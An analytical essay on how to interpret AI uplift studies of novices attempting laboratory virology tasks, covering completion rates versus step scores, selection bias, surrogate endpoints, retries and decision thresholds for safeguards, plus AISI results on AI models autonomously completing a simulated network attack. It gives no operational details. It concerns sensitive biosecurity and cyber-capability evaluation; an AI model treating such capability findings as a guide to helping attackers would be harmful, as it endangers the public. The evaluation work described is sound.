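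The same mechanism helps to explain the result for the core sequence. The observed risk ratio for completing all three tasks was 0.79, but the hierarchical model gives 1.32, with a 95% *credible interval* (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.69 to 2.35. The hierarchical model doesn't include completing all three tasks as an outcome, so Hong and colleagues used it to simulate people attempting each task, then compared the simulated completion rates. The estimate therefore includes the models' advantage in cell culture and virus production, along with the adjusted effect for cloning. Multiplying the observed task rates in each arm also favoured the models, by a ratio of 1.6, so an estimate based on the separate tasks was likely to be above 1.

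The two figures are compatible, because 1.32 is well inside the confidence interval for the observed ratio. The estimate of 1.32 is more precise because the statistical model pools data across the five tasks, assuming that results on each are informative about the others. If the models were unhelpful at the end of cloning, pooling would hide some of this. The data also barely favour pooling. A version of the statistical model with participant effects but no pooling across tasks predicted held-out results only slightly worse, scoring −310.8 against −309.0 for the version that Hong and colleagues chose. They found that the overall estimate was similar across versions but that the estimates for individual tasks were not.

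The team also used the model to predict the effect on a new task of the same general kind, attempted by new people. This gave a risk ratio of 1.42, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. Hong and colleagues call this the effect on a "typical" task and conclude that effects above 2.62 are unlikely. (The confidence interval for the observed completion ratio also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence.)

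A typical risk ratio is hard to apply because the ratio depends on how difficult the task is. In the internet arm, 77.6% of people succeeded at liquid handling, and multiplying that by 1.42 gives an impossible 110%. Five tasks are also very few for estimating how much effects vary between tasks, so the width of the interval depends partly on the prior. The 1.42 figure does not measure the gain in completing a whole chain, for which the model's separate estimate was 1.32.

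### How soon people succeeded

Two arms can end with similar success rates even though participants in one succeeded sooner. Hong and colleagues compared the arms by *restricted mean time*, which is the average number of days to success when anyone who never succeeds counts as taking the full study period. If three people have 53 days and one succeeds on day 10, another on day 20 and the third never, the restricted mean is (10 + 20 + 53)/3 = 27.7 days. This method keeps everyone in the comparison. Averaging only the people who succeeded would leave out those who failed, and they might be different kinds of people in each arm.

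For cell culture, the restricted mean was 33.3 days with the models and 39.3 days without them, a difference of six days (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 11.1 days, P = 0.02). The measure improves both when more people succeed and when they succeed earlier, and 11 more people succeeded in the model arm. By a rough calculation, those extra successes account for about half of the six days, and earlier success accounts for the rest. Participants also worked on several tasks in parallel, so Hong and colleagues treat the time as a measure of general efficiency rather than of speed at one task.

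The method adds little for tasks that few people completed. For the whole core sequence, almost everyone was counted as taking the full 53.0 days, so the restricted means could hardly differ. They were 52.0 days with the models and 51.9 without them. The differences for cloning, virus production and RNA quantification were all under a day and a half, and none was statistically significant.

### Success rates among people who reached a step

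To find where a tool helps, it seems natural to compare the arms' conditional rates, meaning the share of people reaching each step who pass it. These rates are useful for planning, but they can be badly misleading in a comparison between arms. Suppose a study has 100 people in each arm:

| | Reached the step | Finished | Finished, among those who reached the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 40 | 20 | 50% |
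| With the tool | 60 | 22 | 37% |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 1.13 | 0.58 |

More people finish with the tool, yet the conditional rate falls from 50% to 37%. The tool may have done no harm. The 40 people who would have reached the step anyway may still have finished half the time, giving 20 finishers, while the tool helped 20 weaker people reach the step, of whom only two finished. Alternatively, the tool may make later steps harder. If only 16 of the original 40 finished and six of the extra 20 did, the total is also 22.

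Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 comparable, but not the 40 and the 60 who reached the step, because the tool affected who got there. Statisticians call this *selection*, and it arises whenever researchers compare only people who got past an earlier stage.

Researchers can at least work out limits on the tool's effect. If the tool stopped nobody from reaching the step, 40 of the 60 would have got there without it. The other 20 people could include anywhere from none to 20 of the 22 finishers, so between 2 and 22 of those 40 finished. Their success rate with the tool was between 5% and 55%, compared with 50% without it, so the tool could have lowered their success rate a great deal or raised it slightly.

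The trial has a similar pattern in cloning. Among those who reached the milestone, 12 of 22 people succeeded with the models (55%) and 14 of 18 without them (78%). The four extra people who reached it with the models may have been weaker. But even if all four failed, only 12 of the other 18 succeeded, compared with 14 of 18 in the internet arm. This selection effect therefore cannot explain the whole gap, though a difference of two people could easily be chance.

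Virus production shows why an overall rate also needs care. The risk ratio for that task was 1.54, but participants first had to succeed at cell culture, which 53 people did with the models and 42 did without them. Of those, 14 of the 53 with the models (26%) and 9 of the 42 without them (21%) produced virus, a ratio of 1.23. The overall ratio is this 1.23 multiplied by the ratio for getting through cell culture, 1.25, so roughly half of the apparent advantage in virus production (on a log scale) comes from the previous task. Selection could also bias the 1.23, because the models may have changed who got through cell culture.

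Some analysts model the conditional rates directly, with a *continuation-ratio model*:

log [P(Y ≥ k + 1 | Y ≥ k) / P(Y = k | Y ≥ k)] = α_k + βx

The continuation-ratio formula resembles the proportional-odds formula, but it includes only people who reached step k and compares those who went further with those who stopped there. In the study of 200 people above, it gives odds ratios of 2.25 for reaching the step and 0.58 for finishing among those who reached it, while the proportional-odds approach gives 2.25 and 1.13. Both descriptions are correct. The continuation-ratio model suits a chain in which people attempt one step at a time, and it can reproduce the completion rate in each arm. But interpreting 0.58 as the tool's effect on the last step is the selection mistake. Adding participant effects or background measures such as prior skill can reduce the problem, but only to the extent that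 they capture how the people who reach the step differ between arms.

### Many comparisons of the same 153 people

The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look convincing by chance. If the models had no effect on any of the four tasks after the warm-up, and the results were independent, at least one P value would fall below 0.05 in 18.5% of trials (1 − 0.95⁴). The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125 for four tasks. The cell culture result does not meet this threshold in the full group (P = 0.059) or among regular attenders (P = 0.025).

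Hong and colleagues did not correct for this, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative. That is reasonable for a reader who is interested only in cell culture and would have been whatever the other tasks showed. It is less convincing for a reader who singles out cell culture because it had the best result. In their discussion, they write that the models "did improve cell culture performance", which is a firmer claim than a P value of 0.059 supports. The time analysis adds some support. The team planned it before learning who was in which arm, but only as an exploratory analysis.

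The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of task. In the liquid-handling warm-up, the P value was 0.329 for the difference in success rates and 0.36 for the difference in restricted mean time. A log-rank test, which compares how many people had succeeded by each day, gave 0.016. The median person took about two days with the models and three without them, so the models may well have helped people finish the warm-up sooner. But a team that chose among these tests after seeing the results could report either a clear benefit or none.

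Philosophers of statistics disagree about how much it matters whether researchers chose an analysis before or after seeing the results. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), a talk at an AI ethics conference, defends the view that data support a claim poorly if the method would easily have found such support by chance. On this view, an analysis that a team adds after a disappointing headline result deserves less weight, because the team might have kept looking until something favoured the tool. People who accept the *likelihood principle* reject this reasoning. They hold that, once the model is fixed, the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, whatever else the researchers might have tried.

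The dispute matters little in practice for the hierarchical model. Even under the likelihood principle, the result depends on a model that Hong and colleagues chose after the trial. But they chose it for how well it predicted held-out results, which does not in itself favour a larger effect, and the other versions they tried gave similar overall estimates. They also published their code. These steps make it less likely that they searched for a favourable answer, but they do not make the answer more certain. The model still gives a probability of about 22% that the language models either had no effect on completion of the core sequence or reduced it.

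The ordinal, pooled and time analyses all favour the model arm, but they should not count as three separate confirmations. A participant in the model arm who succeeded early at cell culture raises that arm's result in all three. If chance placed a few extra able people in that arm, all three would be biased in its favour, and only a trial with new participants could correct the error.

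## Checking whether gains at steps reach the end

In the Active Site trial, people with the models got further than people without them, but one fewer finished. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug improves a measurement but nobody yet knows whether patients live longer. They call such a measurement a *surrogate endpoint*, an outcome used in place of the one that matters because it appears sooner or more often. A step score is a surrogate for completion, so the methods for judging surrogates apply to it.

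### A heart drug that improved the wrong measure

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. They prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, such as encainide and flecainide, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did prevent deaths. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats a drug had suppressed in a preliminary phase, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

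The drugs suppressed irregular beats, and irregular beats predicted death. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, probably triggering more dangerous rhythms, and the risk of death more than doubled. An intermediate measure that predicts the final outcome in untreated people can still be a poor guide to how a treatment affects that outcome.

Step scores have one advantage over heartbeats, because nobody can finish a task chain without passing its necessary steps, whereas a patient can survive with an irregular heartbeat. If a tool gets more people past a necessary step, more people have a chance to finish, but how many do depends on the rest of the chain.

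### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a way to decide whether a surrogate can stand in for the final outcome. Statisticians usually list his criteria as four:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the final outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the final outcome.
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the final outcome does not depend on the treatment.

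CAST failed the fourth, because patients on the drugs died more often even though their irregular beats were under control.

In a task chain, the third criterion holds automatically for any necessary step that some people pass and then finish, because people who fail the step never finish. The fourth is the demanding one. For each arm,

P(finish) = P(reach the step) × P(finish | reached the step)

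If the last term is the same in both arms, the risk ratio for finishing equals the risk ratio for reaching the step, and the whole gain carries through. If it is lower with the tool, some of the gain is lost. The trial's published counts allow this comparison at four points:

| People who reached | Share who then achieved | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture milestone | Cell culture success | 53/58 (91%) | 42/49 (86%) |
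| Cloning milestone | Cloning success | 12/22 (55%) | 14/18 (78%) |
| RNA milestone | RNA success | 8/14 (57%) | 5/7 (71%) |
| Cell culture success | All three core tasks | 4/53 (8%) | 5/42 (12%) |

The rate is lower with the models in three of the four rows, either because of selection or because the models made later steps harder. Which explanation is right matters for understanding the tool but not for predicting completion, since the gain shrinks either way.

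All these counts are too small to support firm conclusions, as the last row shows. If people in the model arm who succeeded at cell culture had finished at the same rate as those in the internet arm, we would expect 53 × 5/42 = 6.3 finishers, but chance would produce four or fewer about 23% of the time. Even if the whole gain in cell culture had carried through to the end, it would have added only about one finisher, far too few for the trial to detect.

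The second criterion is also hard to check, because doing so requires a trial large enough to show an effect on completion. Researchers who have such a trial need a surrogate only for later studies. Medical researchers can compare many trials of similar treatments to see whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. Too few uplift studies have measured both the surrogate and completion to allow this comparison.

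### When a gain at a step carries through

When there are few trials to compare, researchers can still examine how the steps connect. A gain at one step should lead to more people finishing the task if the step is necessary, if it limits completion, if the extra people who pass it can manage the later steps, and if what they produce at the step is correct.

A step that people can skip fails the first condition. At least four people in the trial succeeded at virus production without reaching the registered milestone, so a tool could change the milestone rate without changing the success rate by the same amount.

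To see why the bottleneck matters, suppose 1,000 people attempt a chain of four steps. Of those who reach each step, 90% pass the first, 80% the second, 10% the third and 50% the fourth. Tool A raises the pass rate at the second step to 100%, while Tool B raises the rate at the third step, the bottleneck, to 30%.

| People who pass | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
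| Step 2 | 720 | 900 | 720 |
| Step 3 | 72 | 90 | 216 |
| Step 4 (finish) | 36 | 45 | 108 |
| Average steps passed | 1.73 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

The two tools raise the average number of steps by almost exactly the same amount, but tool A multiplies completion by 1.25 and tool B triples it. A researcher who reported only the average would miss this difference. Tool A brings 180 more people to the third step, where most of them stop.

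The table assumes that the additional people a tool gets past a step do as well later on as everyone else. Tool B gets 144 more people past the third step, and the table assumes half of them finish. If they were weaker participants and none of them could pass the fourth step, tool B would add no finishers. The tool's effect on completion depends on the later pass rate among people who would have dropped out without it, and an ordinary study cannot identify those people. Researchers can estimate that rate better by letting everyone attempt every part of the task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one.

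### One bad part in a finished product

The last condition, that the output is correct, is the subject of a model from economics. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), Michael Kremer considered products that need many tasks done well. He named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Leaving out capital and the number of workers, the expected value of the product is

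value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the share of the product's value that can be expected to survive one task. A q of 0.9 can mean a 10% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of a tenth of its value. If ten tasks each have a q of 0.9, the product keeps only 35% of its value on average. If nine are perfect and one has a q of zero, the product is worthless, although the average quality of the tasks is 90%. An average step score would rank the second product no lower than the first.

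The Los Alamos pilot has a small example of this. Participants had to get bacteria to make a protein over three days. Passing each day depended mainly on whether the bacteria had grown overnight, and an instrument afterwards checked for the protein. Over two attempts, seven of the ten participants passed all three days, but the instrument confirmed the protein for only five of them. The other two, one from each arm, had grown bacteria but had no detectable protein.

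In Kremer's model, improving one task is worth more when the others are done well. Suppose a tool raises the success rate at one of five independent steps from 50% to 70%. Completion rises from 3.1% to 4.4% for someone with a 50% chance at each of the other four steps, and from 33% to 46% for someone with a 90% chance at each. The risk ratio is 1.4 in both cases, but the second person gains ten times as many percentage points. A study of novices can therefore find a negligible gain in completion from a tool that would raise completion a lot for people with some training.

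The simple version of the model leaves out inspection and repair, which matter because a flaw does the most damage when nobody notices it until the end. Participants in the Active Site trial could have their cloned DNA analysed and get the results within a day, so anyone who found an error could try again.

### Whether people who got further would have finished

Hong and colleagues argue that early progress would matter even without more finishers, because people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish than those who fail early. This is certainly true as a comparison between people. Of the 40 participants who reached the cloning milestone, 26 succeeded at cloning, and none of the other 113 did. But success required passing the milestone, so those who reached it were almost bound to have a higher success rate. The figures meet Prentice's third criterion but don't show whether the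 fourth is met.

Getting further with the models matters if it leads people to finish, perhaps after the eight weeks were over, and some of the trial's results suggest it would. More people got through cell culture with the models, and they then did at least as well at virus production as those who got that far without them. The lead carried over to the next task, though a difference of five people could easily be chance.

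In cloning, by contrast, people in the model arm requested materials sooner, but this did not mean they had solved the underlying problem, since the two arms requested the right materials at similar rates. The SecureBio and RAND recoding showed that even the count of right requests was too high.

A request may also have meant something different in each arm. A person using only the internet probably had to work out much of the design before asking for anything, so a request suggested that they understood it. A person with a chatbot could copy a list of materials from its answer. If so, making a request predicted success less well with a chatbot than without one, and the step would fail the fourth criterion for a surrogate. Hong and colleagues did not test this directly, but a pilot could do so by asking participants to explain their choices when they make a request.

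Participants' opinions changed in a way consistent with the models helping mostly in the early stages. Between weeks two and eight, people in the model arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that models would have helped. The two arms reported similar effort and frustration, so the change probably doesn't just reflect the tasks getting harder. However, opinions are weak evidence about success, and people may have started with high expectations.

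The argument is therefore plausible for cell culture but doubtful for cloning. Participants had to succeed at both, so extra progress in cell culture could not lead more people to finish unless they also got through cloning. A follow-up that gave everyone several more weeks would test the argument directly.

### Studies of shorter chains

Two other studies found larger ratios in favour of the models. Both measured shorter chains, and they counted success differently.

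*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between access to language models and access to only the internet. Another 47 people with a technical background did coding and long-form tasks, and most completed one task in one condition. The study's odds ratio for accuracy was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

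Many of the questions were small versions of a task in which every step must succeed, since a full mark required choosing every correct statement and no wrong ones. The researchers also calculated how many changes each answer would need to become correct, which amounts to a step score. People with models did better on both measures. But answering a question doesn't require carrying anything through to a later stage, which removes most of the ways a gain can be lost.

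The exception was a long-form virology task, where people with models averaged 0.534 and people without them averaged 0.582. Both groups had received the main scientific paper they needed, and the researchers suspect this removed the step where models would have helped most. The participants' instructions also left out a required section by mistake. Length alone does not explain the result, because on one of the coding tasks people scored 0.778 with models and 0.167 without.

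The Los Alamos pilot was closer to a real chain, but with five people per arm its ratio depends heavily on the definition of success. The paper's table of individual results gives these counts:

| Criterion | Internet only (of 5) | With ChatGPT (of 5) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all three days, first attempt | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Passed all three days, within two attempts | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
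| Protein confirmed, first attempt | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Protein confirmed, within two attempts | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

A rough 95% confidence interval for the first row, 0.45 to 20, includes both the Active Site result and the gain on computer-based tasks, so we can't tell from the pilot which is more typical. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most people without the model completed it, although some had help from experts. Three of the five people without the model finished within two attempts, so the ratio would have been only 1.7 even if everyone with the model had succeeded.

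The ratios 4.16, 3.0 and 0.79 don't show that the benefit of AI fades as work moves from the screen to the laboratory, because they measure different things. The first is an odds ratio for answers, the second is a risk ratio for people on their first attempt, and the third is a risk ratio for people with eight weeks and as many attempts as they could fit in. The starting rates, which limit how large each ratio can be, also differ.

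If models had helped as much in the Active Site trial as they did at the computer, an odds ratio of 4.16, completion would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, giving 17 finishers in the model arm instead of four. That is a risk ratio of 3.4, above the upper limit of 2.62 in the trial's confidence interval. The gain on computer-based questions evidently did not lead to an equal gain in completing the laboratory tasks, though it may have led to a much smaller one. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the age of the models is not an obvious explanation for the difference.

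*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two larger studies, argues that the laboratory trial tested physical execution while the computer-based study tested knowledge and reasoning, and that the mental barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. This division oversimplifies cloning, where many participants failed at choosing materials, before their manual skill mattered. The commentary also notes that nobody has tested novices who design an experiment with AI and leave the bench work to trained staff or automated equipment. The later steps would then be much easier to pass, so more of a gain at the design stage could reach the end.

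### An exercise where step counts moved first

Step counts can also rise well before any attempt succeeds, and later prove to be an early sign of completions. This happened when AI models attempted the 32-step simulated network attack, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a fixed computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, while the completion rate stayed at zero.

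Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with a larger budget but still did not finish. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the exercise. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Someone tracking only completions would have seen no change for 20 months and then a sudden jump.

Later scores varied, as small counts do. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported two completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5, while AISI reported three in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed six attempts in ten. NIST, the US standards agency, later reported one completion in ten for Kimi K3, which reached step 17 on average. By then, the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

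A simple calculation shows what to expect if there is no bottleneck. Suppose every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. If the chance of passing each step is p, the average number of steps is p + p² + … + p³² and the completion rate is p³². Each average then corresponds to one completion rate:

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Expected completions in ten | Actual completions in ten |
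|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |

All three models finished less often than they would have if every step had been equally hard. Attempts may have tended to get stuck at the same difficult steps, though some may also have stopped because they ran out of computing budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a clearer sign of a bottleneck. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that step counts alone cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

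Researchers could have taken useful warning from the step counts if they had assumed that progress would continue. This is probably because successive models improved at many things at once, so they became able to pass later steps along with earlier ones. Progress may not follow the same pattern with a tool that helps people with only a few steps.

The change was even sharper on a harder exercise. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) described AISI's results on a better-defended network with no attack route planted in advance. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. However, a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Without a planted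 route, designers also have no obvious list of steps to score, so it is harder to tell how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

None of these figures measures uplift, because the models worked alone. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A model's own score is a poor measure of that help, because people may use the model badly or add skills it lacks. On one set of molecular biology questions in the computer-based study, models alone scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253.

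### Time and retries

A completion rate also depends on how many attempts people get. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Retries change the apparent uplift as well. Suppose a tool doubles the chance of success per attempt, from 5% to 10%:

| Attempts allowed | Success without tool | Success with tool | Risk difference (points) | Risk ratio |
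|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 25 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 79% | 96% | 17 | 1.2 |

As people are allowed more attempts, the risk ratio falls steadily, while the risk difference grows and then shrinks as nearly everyone succeeds. Two studies of the same tool can therefore report quite different uplift if one allows more attempts. In the Los Alamos pilot, the risk ratio for passing all three days fell from 3.0 to 1.3 with a second attempt, although with ten people the drop could be due to chance.

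The 40% figure assumes that every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. If 5% of people always succeed and the rest never do, only 5% will have succeeded after ten attempts. If half of people have a 10% chance on each attempt and the other half have none, 33% will have. Learning from mistakes would raise the figure.

In the Active Site trial, where attempts were unlimited, participants who succeeded at cloning needed a median of two attempts in both arms. If every participant had made up to ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the median among those who succeeded would have been five. Either participants had time for only a few attempts, or the successful ones were better at the task than the others. A longer trial could have produced many more successes if time was the limit, but it might have added few if the difference was skill.

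The chance of finishing also depends on whether a person who fails a step must start again from the beginning. If each of three steps succeeds half the time, someone who can make three attempts from the beginning has a 33% chance of finishing. If they can keep what they have made and try each step up to three times, the chance is 67%. In the Los Alamos pilot, two of the four people who retried in the internet arm apparently resumed on day two, while both people who retried with the model went back to day one.

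Romero-Severson and colleagues base a rule of thumb for sample size on persistence: the group with the tool should be about as large as one divided by the chance that a determined person gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group needs about 100 people, which gives some hope of observing a success that happens 1% of the time. A group that size would still have no successes 37% of the time. But a person who has a 1% chance of success per attempt and gives up after only 1% of failures would eventually succeed about half the time, if the attempts were independent.

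Repeating an attempt costs less with an AI model than with a person. A model that completes the 32-step exercise in 30% of attempts would have a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it used up its computing budget, so a larger budget might have raised its completion rate above 30%. But AISI's exercise had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, a failed first attempt could alert the defenders and make a second one much less likely to succeed.

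## Weighing completion against step scores

Uplift studies usually exist to inform a decision, such as whether an AI developer should restrict a model. The completion rate measures the outcome that matters, but it is imprecise when few people finish. Step scores are more precise, but a gain at a step may never reach the end. A reader who has both can take them in this order:

1. State the decision and whose success matters for it.
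2. Before seeing any results, set the smallest effect that would change the decision, in percentage points and as a ratio.
3. Read the interval for completion, rather than only the best estimate or the P value.
4. Check which of the effects that matter lie outside that interval.
5. Use the step results to find where the tool helped, and to judge the effects that completion has left open.
6. Say what further result would change the verdict.

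The right comparison for a tool depends on the decision being made. Active Site compared models with the internet, which suits the question of whether AI adds to what novices could do before chatbots. A company about to release another model has the narrower question of whether it adds to what existing models offer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The rubric listed 14 items that a workable plan should contain. Fewer Beam plans than Kimi K3 plans scored above zero, and the best Beam plan scored lower than the best Kimi K3 plan. This is some evidence that Beam would add little for someone who already has Kimi K3, but it doesn't show how much either model adds to the internet.

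### How large an effect matters

Suppose 100 people a year attempt something dangerous, and a tool doubles their success rate. If the rate was 0.1% without the tool, the tool adds one success every ten years, but if it was 30%, the tool adds 30 successes a year.

Suppose also that safeguards would prevent all the extra successes, and that each success does 50 times as much harm as a year of safeguards costs. If the tool really doubles success, the safeguards prevent harm worth five times their cost in the first case and 1,500 times their cost in the second. They are worth having if

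probability of the effect × harm prevented > cost of the safeguards

The developer should therefore act if the probability of a doubling is above 20% (1/5) in the first case, or above about 0.07% (1/1,500) in the second. If a study left an 8% chance of a doubling, the safeguards would be justified only in the second case, even though the ratio is the same in both.

A threshold in percentage points reflects this difference. A ratio is still useful because study participants may start from a different success rate than the people the decision is about. If the ratio is roughly the same for both groups, researchers can apply it to the second group's starting rate.

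The rule also shows how the threshold depends on the consequences of each mistake. A false alarm brings the burden of unnecessary safeguards, including refusals to answer legitimate scientific questions. A missed danger brings the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. The developer should act at a probability of 50% if that harm is twice as great as the burden of the safeguards, and at 1% if it is 100 times as great.

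A missed danger is less serious if the developer can correct it later. According to the METR essay, a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable when a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards and misuse is unlikely. This does not apply to an irreversible release, which should therefore have a lower threshold.

The essay also separates when a company should start developing safeguards from when those safeguards must work reliably. Building a safeguard is less burdensome than imposing it on every user, so weaker evidence can justify building one. Gains at intermediate steps could reasonably justify starting the work, even if they are too indirect to justify restricting a model.

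In practice, developers have acted on weak evidence. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. That is a very low threshold for acting, and the Active Site result would not have been enough to lift those precautions.

We can apply the procedure to the trial using two thresholds, a doubling and an uplift of 15 percentage points, which the METR essay gives as an example of a larger uplift. The trial's interval of −9.9 to +6.9 points excludes a 15-point uplift, but the same interval expressed as a ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, does not exclude a doubling. These thresholds illustrate the method, but they carry less weight because they were chosen after the trial.

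### The headline result as evidence

An interval only separates the effects inside it from those outside, although some effects inside it fit the data much better than others. *Likelihoods* allow a finer comparison. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true.

If each person in the model arm finishes with probability p, the probability that four particular people finish and the other 73 do not is p⁴(1 − p)⁷³. For the internet arm, where five finished and 71 did not, the corresponding probability is p⁵(1 − p)⁷¹. Multiplying the two gives the likelihood for the whole trial.

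If the models have no effect, both arms share one rate. The rate that fits best is 9/153 = 5.88%, and the likelihood is

0.0588⁹ × 0.9412¹⁴⁴ = 1.36 × 10⁻¹⁵

If the models double completion, the rate is p in the internet arm and 2p in the model arm. The best fit is p = 3.88%, which gives

0.0775⁴ × 0.9225⁷³ × 0.0388⁵ × 0.9612⁷¹ = 0.53 × 10⁻¹⁵

Both numbers are tiny because any exact pattern of 153 results is improbable, so only their ratio matters. It is 1.36/0.53 = 2.6, so the data favour no effect over a doubling by about 2.6 to 1. The same calculation works for other effects:

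| Effect of the models on completion | Best-fitting rates (internet, models) | Expected finishers (actual: 5 and 4) | Odds in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 7.8%, 3.9% | 5.9 and 3.0 | 1.2 to 1 |
| None | 5.9%, 5.9% | 4.5 and 4.5 | – |
| Multiplied by 1.32 | 5.1%, 6.7% | 3.8 and 5.1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Doubled | 3.9%, 7.8% | 2.9 and 6.0 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Multiplied by five | 1.9%, 9.5% | 1.4 and 7.3 | 39 to 1 |

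A simpler calculation, using only the nine finishers, gives a similar answer. If the model has no effect, each finisher has about a one in two chance of being in the model arm, and the probability that exactly four of the nine are in that arm is 24.6%. If the model doubles the completion rate, each finisher's chance rises to about two in three, and the probability of exactly four falls to 10.2%. The observed split is therefore 2.4 times as likely with no effect as with a doubling.

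Odds of 2.6 to 1 are weak evidence. Someone who began by thinking no effect and a doubling equally likely would now put them at about 72% and 28%. Someone who began by thinking a doubling three times as likely as no effect would still slightly favour a doubling, at 54%. The evidence against a fivefold gain is much stronger, and would reduce a 50% belief in one to about 2.5%. These conversions are approximate because they use the best-fitting rates, whereas a full Bayesian calculation would average over all plausible rates.

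A doubling of the completion rate remains possible partly because nobody knows the unaided rate precisely. A doubling fits the data if the true unaided rate is about 3.9% and the internet arm had five finishers by luck. If other evidence had established that 6.6% of novices finish unaided, the four finishers in the model arm would count against a doubling by 13 to 1. More data on unaided completion would therefore make the model arm's results more informative.

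### How far the step results should move a reader

The step-by-step results raise the probability that the models helped at all, but barely change the probability that they helped a lot. With a flat prior on the logarithm of the effect, the completion counts alone give about a 36% probability that the models raised completion, and about 8% that they at least doubled it. The hierarchical model, which pools success at all five tasks, gives 78% for any increase, and its published interval implies roughly 7% for a doubling.

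| | Any increase in completion | At least a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Completion counts alone | 36% | 8% |
| Hierarchical model | 78% | 7% |
| Equal weight to both | 57% | 7–8% |

The pooled estimate is higher but also more precise, so using it barely changes the probability that the ratio exceeds 2. A reader who cares only about a doubling therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute over the exploratory analyses, but one who would act on any increase has to decide how much to trust a model that the team chose after the trial. The last row applies one possible discount, and some benefit is still slightly more likely than not.

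The analysis by step measures how far people got, not whether they finished, so it is more useful for finding where the model helped. The chat transcripts fit the pattern in the scores. Hong and colleagues found that participants readily obtained step-by-step instructions for cell culture, where the model arm did better and needed fewer attempts. Participants struggled to get correct answers for cloning, which required the models to analyse DNA sequences. These results suggest that models that analyse sequences better should raise the share of people who choose the right materials, a prediction that could be registered for the next trial.

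### Forecasts before and after the result

Parry and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecasts were that 12% of participants would complete the task without models and 27% with them. At those rates, about 30 people would have finished in a trial of this size, but only nine did.

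Virologists were furthest from the actual rates, with median forecasts of 30% without the models and 40% with them. Superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. But the virologists' medians imply that the models would multiply the rate by only 1.3, compared with 2.0 for the superforecasters. The virologists overestimated how easy the work was for novices, though they may have been more realistic about how much the models would add. With so few people in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

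The survey also asked for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because the trial provided only weak evidence for distinguishing no effect from a doubling.

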